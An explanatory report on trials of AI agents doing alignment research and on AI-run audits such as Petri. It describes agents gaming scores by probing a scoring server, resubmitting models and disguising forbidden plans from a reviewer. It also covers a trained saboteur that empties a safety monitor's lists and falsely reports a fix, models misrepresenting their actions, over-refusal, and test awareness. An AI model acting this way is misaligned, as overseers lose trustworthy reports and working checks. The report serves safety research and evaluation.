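One approach is generalisation: training an agent on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But nobody can reliably grade the experiments it designs, and if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict flawed tests. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or the way to grade the hard task that they lacked to begin with.

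The other alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two agents argue about a claim until a person needs to judge only one disputed step. But some of the smaller questions will still lack clear answers. For example, someone may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next research agent, and a mistake there could invalidate the whole assessment. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but researchers don't yet know how often they do.

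Combining the answers is another obstacle. Debate suits a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. In the example, a person could judge each of the five studies correctly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 14.

Safety engineers sometimes map such dependencies in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how the probability of one claim depends on others. The assessor could include the claim that models can't recognise tests and link all five studies to it. This works only for assumptions that somebody has identified. An agent could instead pick a few key studies, leaving fewer dependencies to track, but people would have to trust its choice.

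Several of these questions can be tested by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known results. They also suggest that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Like the flaws DARPA planted in software, this second test would measure recall, at least for the kinds of error the first team thought to plant. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently, and the field has not agreed on what would count as good enough.

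## Field trials of AI agents doing alignment research

Anthropic has run two large trials in which agents worked on alignment problems that a computer can score. The trials show in detail how agents raise a score and which checks catch a false gain, but they can't settle how agents would handle the fuzzy questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first trial, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The trial used a small open model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

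The score is called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the two, so its score is 0.75.

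Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, those scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The agents devised their own methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They had far more time than the researchers, who would have worked a total of about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that agents can make progress on such a problem than that they are better researchers than humans.

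### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and tried to remove patterns that would reveal the answers. The agents still found several ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some shortcuts relied on features of the data. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents grouped the programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more mistakes. They also ran the programs against tests, which gives accurate answers but doesn't involve learning from a weak teacher.

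Other shortcuts relied on the scoring server, which accepted unlimited submissions. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the right answer from whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random starting points, kept the version with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

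Limiting submissions helped little because the agents rationed them. Learning five answers takes only about six submissions, which most limits allow. Only a very strict limit, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed the shortcuts, but it would also leave an honest researcher with very little feedback.

The researchers had also included out-of-distribution tests, which use a different kind of data from the training set. The maths test used problems from a different competition, and the coding test used harder problems. Such tests catch methods that depend on quirks of the training set, but some of the shortcuts worked on the new data too. For example, if the most common answer is usually right in both sets of maths problems, a student that ignores its teacher and gives that answer will do well on both.

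Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts. They had also chosen the chat task for the main result because it was harder to cheat on. But the agents saw their test scores throughout, so 0.97 is not strictly a held-out result. Trying many methods and keeping the one with the best test score selects partly for luck, even without cheating.

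### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers then applied two of the chat methods to the maths and coding tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths. On coding it scored 0.47, about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

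The test on a production model was less successful. One method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested on a production model.

Wen and colleagues tried a method that estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its answers using the student's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. They suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B. They may be right, but a single attempt can't show whether the method doesn't transfer or the set-up was poor.

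### Ten alignment failures

The second trial, from August 2026, is closer to the safety training that developers do before releasing a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models by training them. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes.

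The score on each benchmark is the closed fraction, the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closes:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model is honest in 60% of a benchmark's tests before training and 80% after it, training has closed half the gap to 100%, so the closed fraction is 0.5. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of their product, so fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43. A method has to improve every benchmark, because a single fraction of zero makes the overall score zero. With an ordinary average, fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and zero would give 0.43.

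In a separate experiment, a team of agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). So an agent's success on a single benchmark is poor evidence that it has fixed the underlying failure.

In the main runs, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with a lot of room to improve, so the gains might be smaller on a typical model.

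### The safeguards

Before training a model, an agent writes a short paper that describes its method, data and reasoning but contains no results. The system then freezes the paper so the agent can't invent a new explanation once it knows the score. But this doesn't prevent anyone from choosing whichever of 150 methods scored highest by luck.

A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or takes training examples from the agent itself or a larger model. A second check rejects the method if the code doesn't match the paper or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the work. Any change to the code requires a new approval. But the reviewer and the agents are the same model, so they may share blind spots.

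The agent submits a trained model, and a separate program tests it on questions the agent never sees. For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark entirely hidden, in files the agents' user account had no permission to read. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these tests were easier than others. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was new games from a collection the agents were already working on, while for prompt injection it was a different kind of task.

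The capability checks cover general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method fails only if the model's score falls clearly outside the margin of error, so a drop of about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following got worse in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be noise, but drops in all ten probably aren't, even though some runs shared a starting model. The abstract of the August report claimed that the methods worked "while preserving general capability". A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), changes this to "largely preserving" and removes "Reliably" from the title.

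The researchers also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model probes another through conversation. These results are especially useful because nobody had used them to choose a method in the main runs. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure.

The improvement was much larger for prompt injection than for deception, however. In three-turn conversations, the best prompt-injection method lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, where 10 is the worst behaviour and 1 the best. That is 86% of the possible improvement, similar to the 79% on the benchmarks. The best deception method lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the possible improvement, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner, so higher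 benchmark scores may have stopped reflecting more honest behaviour.

Finally, the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so this test can't show whether the methods would work on a frontier model.

### Attempted cheating

After each run, a monitor read the full records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. Chen and colleagues report attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than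 one category.

Only one of the cheating attempts that the monitor found, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The safeguards seem to have worked against these attempts, but the monitor's recall is unknown, so 2.4% may be an underestimate.

If people checked a random 300 of the other 1,562 records and found no cheating, the 95% upper limit on missed attempts would be about 16, by the rule given earlier for random samples. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, though a model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

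### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. These participants had up to eight hours per idea and had to follow the same rules as the agents. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | Agents' best method | Best accepted human idea | Human ideas | Hours until agents took the lead |
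|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 51% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 | 7.4 |

The percentages come from Chen and colleagues and show how much of the safety gap was closed. An idea that failed a capability check counts as zero. The only human idea for power seeking failed that check. It would otherwise have scored 23%, which the agents took 3.5 hours to beat.

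The agents did better than the people on all seven failures, but the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. This matters a great deal when one benchmark that fails to improve reduces the whole score to zero, because an agent could find the problem and try again.

The last column suggests that the agents' first attempts weren't much better. On jailbreaks, five agents worked for 14.5 hours before any of their methods beat a human idea that had closed only 10% of the gap. Their advantage seems to come mainly from trying many methods and learning from the scores. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, but think the result supports having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

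Choosing the best of about 150 scored methods also exaggerates the agents' lead. Suppose that 150 methods each truly close 40% of the gap, but their measured scores have random error with a standard deviation of about five points. The highest measured score would average about 53%. No failure had more than seven human ideas, and the highest of seven such scores would average about 47%. Error of this size could account for much of the 14-point lead on sycophancy, but not for the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

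Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over humans look larger in one comparison and smaller in another. Its chart for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human proposal. That fits a comparison of the agents' 82% with a human idea's 68%, but that idea failed a capability check, and the best accepted human idea scored 51%.

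In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests agents may not need a person to propose a first method, but in both groups people had already decided which failures to work on and how to measure them.

### Training a more capable Claude model

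Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This result is more impressive than the production test in April, but the evidence is weaker than in the main August runs. The agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% figure is also the best of many attempts. A fairer comparison would test both versions of Opus 4.8 on an audit the agent had never used.

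Similar week-long runs on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, show how an agent can exploit an audit. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission received 48.0 points, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun refusing too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission scored 21.6. Without a check for excessive refusals, the agents' best safety score would have been more than twice as high, partly because they had made the model less useful.

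### How the two designs compare

| | April trial | August trial |
|---|---|---|
| What agents submit | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model |
| Scores agents see | The test score itself | Several benchmarks, but not the held-out one |
| Attempted cheating | Several kinds, with no count | 39 of 1,601 methods |
| Human comparison | Two people tuning methods for seven days | 30 ideas, with no chance to revise them |
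| Test on a Claude model | +0.5 points, within noise | 65% of the gap, on the audit used for training |

The August design blocks most of the April shortcuts. An agent that submits a model can't change one prediction at a time to discover the right answers, and it can't run test programs it never sees. Repeated scoring remained a weakness, because resubmitting the same model was the only kind of cheating that reached the top of a leaderboard. Scoring each leading method again on fresh questions would remove most of the benefit of a lucky result.

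The trials also produced conflicting results on how to organise a team. In April, agents with different starting directions made much faster progress than agents without them. In August, giving five agents five different human ideas did not help, and the variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The tasks and models differed, and the April comparison used only one team for each condition. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition in another experiment, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure, so a finding about agents from a single run may not hold up.

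Neither trial tested agents on conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes this from running experiments and improving particular AI systems. The agents did those two kinds of work, while people chose the problems and the benchmarks.

### Repeating the results

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who study how well agents can reproduce social-science results, distinguish reproducibility from replicability. A result is reproducible if other people get it again from the same data, and replicable if similar methods give a similar result on new data. The easiest test of reproducibility is to rerun the original code. Writing new code from the published description is harder, but it can expose mistakes in the original code.

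The August papers should make both tests possible, because the reviewer rejects any paper that omits an important detail. Both teams have published their code. Rerunning one of the August methods takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. Repeating the whole April search would cost about $18,000 and might produce a different method. Repeated August searches on deception closed 85% of the gap on average, close to the main run's 82%, so that result did not depend on one lucky search.

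The tests on new datasets and larger models are evidence that the results replicate, but the researchers who ran the trials also ran these tests. An outside team could choose new benchmarks after the methods were final, which would rule out that the original benchmarks happened to suit the agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which is about improving AI capabilities, includes another useful check. It compares how much an agent sped up a piece of code in isolation with how much that code sped up actual model training.

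OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but this is not evidence that the findings are correct.

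*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Human ideas did not help in the August study, but its agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen. Human guidance may matter more when the task is to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduced HackBench, a test on which current research agents were not good enough at locating hacks. If that weakness extends to the models that monitor other agents' work, a low count of attempted cheating is less reassuring.

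## AI-run audits and red-team tests of other models

In the August trial, researchers used Petri to check whether their trained models behaved better. Developers also use auditing agents like Petri to help assess new models before release. Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### How an auditing agent works

A Petri audit involves an auditor model, a judge model and the target, which is the model under test. The audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation for the auditor to create. In one seed, the target receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

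The auditor turns the seed into a full scenario. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), send the target messages, invent tools for it and make up the tools' results. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the opening words of the target's answer. Any company files that the target deletes during an audit are invented, and the auditor writes what the target sees next.

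The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on behaviors such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action nobody requested. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the seeds.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an audit with 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed, giving 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds tempt a model to misbehave. Grok 4, for example, deceived users more often than the other models did. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it often acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done. That description is a stronger finding than the score because anyone can check it against the transcripts.

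### Unrealistic scenarios

An auditor that improvises a whole computer system makes mistakes, such as giving inconsistent results when the target uses the same tool twice. Better simulation can remove these clues that the scenario is a test. Other clues, such as the target's unusual authority, are part of the task itself, and removing them would often remove the temptation the seed is meant to create.

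Petri 2.0 added a realism classifier, a model that checks what the auditor writes before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if it seems implausible. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate of evaluation awareness, meaning recognition or suspicion of being tested, by a median of 47.3%. The rate counts only awareness that the target put into words.

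Several models also took less unprompted initiative in the more realistic scenarios. This is not clear evidence of better behaviour, because the researchers had made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and the transcripts suggested that some targets had missed them. Making an audit more realistic can therefore make it less sensitive.

In another experiment, Anthropic measured how often a judge model mistook an audit transcript for a real one. The judge would make this mistake about half the time if the imitation were perfect. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% on scenarios about reward hacking. In very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, the task itself was still the main sign that the transcript came from an audit.

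An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that customers use, with its real system prompt and tools, while the auditor plays the human user. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, built Dish with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Dish should remove many of the simulation's mistakes, but a request to do something outrageous will still look like a test.

### The saboteur audit

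Anthropic trained dangerous models to test whether its audits would catch them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of an internal Claude model that sabotaged Anthropic's own work.

The researchers told a model to sabotage tasks and let it plan privately. They then removed the instruction and the plan from the transcripts and trained three saboteur models on what remained. Two trained on mostly subtle sabotage, and one of these also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over its conduct. The third trained on openly destructive acts, such as deleting test data. The researchers did not train any of the three to evade an audit.

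Petri audited the three saboteurs and two benign models with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, so all five verdicts were correct.

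Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only the openly destructive saboteur. The other two had also left clear evidence, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, and the judge had almost always flagged it in the individual transcripts. Combining the results across transcripts hid this evidence. For example, if 10 of 2,000 transcripts score 0.9 for sabotage and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.2035, barely above the 0.2 expected with no sabotage. Bowman caught the two subtler saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

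The benign models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs and both benign models would have stood out on their scores alone. The scores could show that something was wrong with a model, but someone had to read the transcripts to learn whether it was sabotage.

### What five models can show

Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32. Bowman also found examples of overt sabotage by every saboteur, which is better evidence than the perfect score. But with only three saboteurs, the audit's recall could be as low as 37%, by the 95% standard used earlier for random samples. With only two benign models, its false-positive rate could be as high as 78%.

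Testing more models of the same kind would narrow these ranges but wouldn't make the test more realistic. Bowman knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, but the auditor of a real model doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them.

The result also can't be extended to a model that hides its sabotage. If each harmful act looked like an honest mistake, no single transcript would be incriminating. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively. A model could also recognise the audit and behave well until it was over. The experiment is good evidence only that Petri and a careful reader together can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide.

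### Transcripts that nobody reads

Bowman could read only a small share of the transcripts, so the audit depended on the judge giving high scores to the ones worth reading. A larger search can lose evidence before scoring, when someone decides which transcripts to include.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search led to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

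Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is a useful test of recall, but an easy one, because the company already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude also did not review the 98% of transcripts that the scan left unflagged.

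### How often judges are wrong

The saboteur experiment doesn't give an error rate for the judge on single transcripts. The best available measurements come from related work in which models look for misbehaviour in agents' logs or in a product's answers.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a second-hand account, describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs. They raised three false alarms for every two real catches, so 40% of their flags were correct. That could be acceptable if someone reads every flagged log, but an automatic count of flagged logs would be about two and a half times the true number.

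A very low base rate in everyday use can reduce precision much further. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, for problems with student safety, tone and teaching quality. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. Precision rose to 49% after the company ran a judge several times and kept a flag only if every run agreed, chose the best judge model for each type of problem, and relaxed the scoring rules.

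Changes like these usually reduce recall, so Russell also tested the judges on a set of invented, egregious failures. All 21 judges still caught every one, but they may now miss more of the mild failures. An alignment audit that adopted the same changes would need a test set of subtle misbehaviour, which is much harder to write.

UK AISI tested a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples of cheating found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower limits. The estimated miss rate is probably too low, because the examples people found may be easier to detect than the ones they overlooked.

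*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model acting as a judge can replace human annotators, using only a modest set of examples labelled by people. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, the models could sometimes replace people, and the wording of the prompt affected the quality of the judge. A team would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed the judge's model or instructions. Passing would show that the judge agrees with people, which is less useful for sabotage that people can't recognise.

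### When the auditor and the target are related

In its guidance on judge models, Google warns that judges can miss unsafe answers and favour long ones, according to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). Google also warns that judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, as Goel and colleagues found. This matters in alignment audits because Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones. If both models learned that a certain kind of misleading answer is acceptable, the judge may give such an answer a low score for deception.

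The auditor can also share blind spots with the target. If it doesn't generate a scenario that could elicit a certain kind of misbehavior, the judge will have no transcript of that misbehavior to score, and adding a second judge won't help. Seeds written by outsiders could help, and Anthropic has asked other researchers to contribute them.

Petri 2.0's published comparison of models used auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI and judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A transcript is worth reading when the judges disagree about it. Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different companies also share errors, so agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

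### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Other published figures are much lower, mainly because they measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives Anthropic's figure for an earlier model, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* gives two figures from UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figure Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2.

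| Model | Tester | What the tester counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Correctly identified an evaluation | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Disclosed that it was aware of one | 2.3% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Awareness affected a substantive choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

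The two figures for Opus 4.6 show why researchers can't rely on what a model writes to judge whether it recognizes an evaluation. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%), so a count of disclosures would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. The 47.3% reduction that Anthropic reported for Petri 2.0 has the same weakness. Anthropic expects more realistic scenarios to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

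For the 43% figure, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three slightly older Claude models. The 43% figure is closer to what an assessor needs than the 96%, but it depends on another judge and doesn't measure whether the choices became better or worse.

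### What a clean audit means

A clean result could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it never suspected a test, 2,000 transcripts would contain about 20 cases of misbehaviour, and the audit would almost certainly find some. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, only 80 transcripts could show misbehaviour, and there would be a 45% chance that none did.

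If the judge misses nothing, 2,000 clean transcripts would normally put an upper bound of 0.15% on the misbehaviour rate. With only 80 informative transcripts, the bound rises to 3.7%. Even that may be too low, because the scenarios that arouse no suspicion are probably the ordinary ones, which give the model less reason to misbehave.

This example assumes the worst about the 96%. A model that considers it may be in a test can still decide that it probably isn't, or behave the same way regardless, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do. But cheema argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount its audits.

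Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by increasing or reducing that awareness. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported that removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour (talk summarised in Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). This pattern would make clean audits misleading. The size of the effect may differ between models, so each new model needs its own measurement.

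A model's awareness that it is being tested is a much weaker reason to dismiss a bad result than a good one. UK AISI investigated a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. In replays of the scenario, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The paper advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could cause harm.

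Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing the disclosures about how the company's models behaved in cybersecurity tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines auditing agents with monitoring of its models during training and internal use. A model may be less likely to think it is being tested during its daily work, but monitoring can detect misbehaviour only after it has begun.

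### Models that help to test themselves

IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software that runs their own evaluations and records the scores. A misaligned model could use this work to influence its results. An honest mistake could also distort them, for instance if a fix dropped every run that ended in an error and the model tended to misbehave in those runs.

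One transcript from the saboteur audit shows how such a change might look. Someone asks the model to fix a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The model empties the lists of deceptive and self-preserving behaviours that the monitor looks for, then reports that the service is fixed. The monitor would probably restart normally, so a check that it was running would pass. Testing it on a few transcripts of known misbehaviour would show that it no longer detected anything.

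The same precaution would work for an evaluation. After a model changes the evaluation's code, people can rerun the tests on older models with known scores, including some that misbehave. This would expose a change that affected every model's results, but could miss one that affected only the new model's, so someone would still have to review the code.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may find gaps in the argument, and people can check each objection it raises. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, because the assessment is about Claude models. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

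### What outside reviewers can verify

Petri is open source, so anyone can run its seeds against a released model and read the transcripts. Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs partly so that people would see its results as neutral. Repeating a company's audit before release is harder, because outsiders need access to the unreleased model and enough time to test it.

METR (2026) reviewed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, in which it could see the model's reasoning. Its summary on Mythos 5.2 covered the same question on a similar basis. Anthropic could review and edit both drafts, although METR approved the final text. METR agreed with Anthropic about the models'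 ability to do AI research, but neither review was a second opinion on the alignment audit.

Checking for unspoken evaluation awareness requires white-box access, which lets testers examine and alter a model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about models that can deceive them. Evaluators who can only send the model messages cannot, for example, run experiments like Hobbhahn's.

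Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. Its main reason is that some dangerous behaviour appears long before the final version that outsiders usually test. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal. But an evaluator with that access could also read the transcripts behind an average score and inspect any changes a model had made to its own tests, which someone reading a published summary can't do.

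## Tests and incidents that show whether the agent itself can be trusted

An evaluator who can see everything a model has done still has to judge what it would do elsewhere. That depends on the model's ability (what it can do when it tries) and its inclination (what it tends to do without being told). An agent that is inclined to mislead its users but can't is harmless only until it improves. One that could mislead them but isn't inclined to is trustworthy until something, such as another round of training, changes its inclinations.

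### Do models sabotage safety research unprompted?

Kirk and colleagues at UK AISI tested inclination in 2026 by having four Claude models act as research agents at an AI company. The models worked in the real Claude Code program, while another model simulated the results of their commands, based on eight real research projects. The 270 scenarios varied the aim of the research, the type of work, and whether the model was studying itself or a different model. A self-interested model might resist some of these aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself.

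None of the four models sabotaged the research. The grading model flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false positive. If each model went through each scenario once, the 95% upper limit on each model's sabotage rate in scenarios like these is about 1.1%. This limit assumes that the grader missed no sabotage, which reviewing only the flagged transcripts can't confirm.

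Mythos Preview completed only part of the task in 33.3% of runs and Opus 4.7 Preview in 13.7%, typically because they openly left a hard-to-reverse step, such as launching a run, to a person. This isn't sandbagging, because the user knows what is missing.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes earlier tests of four models, also reports no confirmed sabotage, though it does report frequent refusals. To check for motive, the researchers compared the models' work on three kinds of task: safety research that could lead to the model's replacement, general research with the same risk of replacement, and general research with no such risk. A model that did worse only on the safety research would arouse suspicion, even if each piece of poor work looked like an honest mistake.

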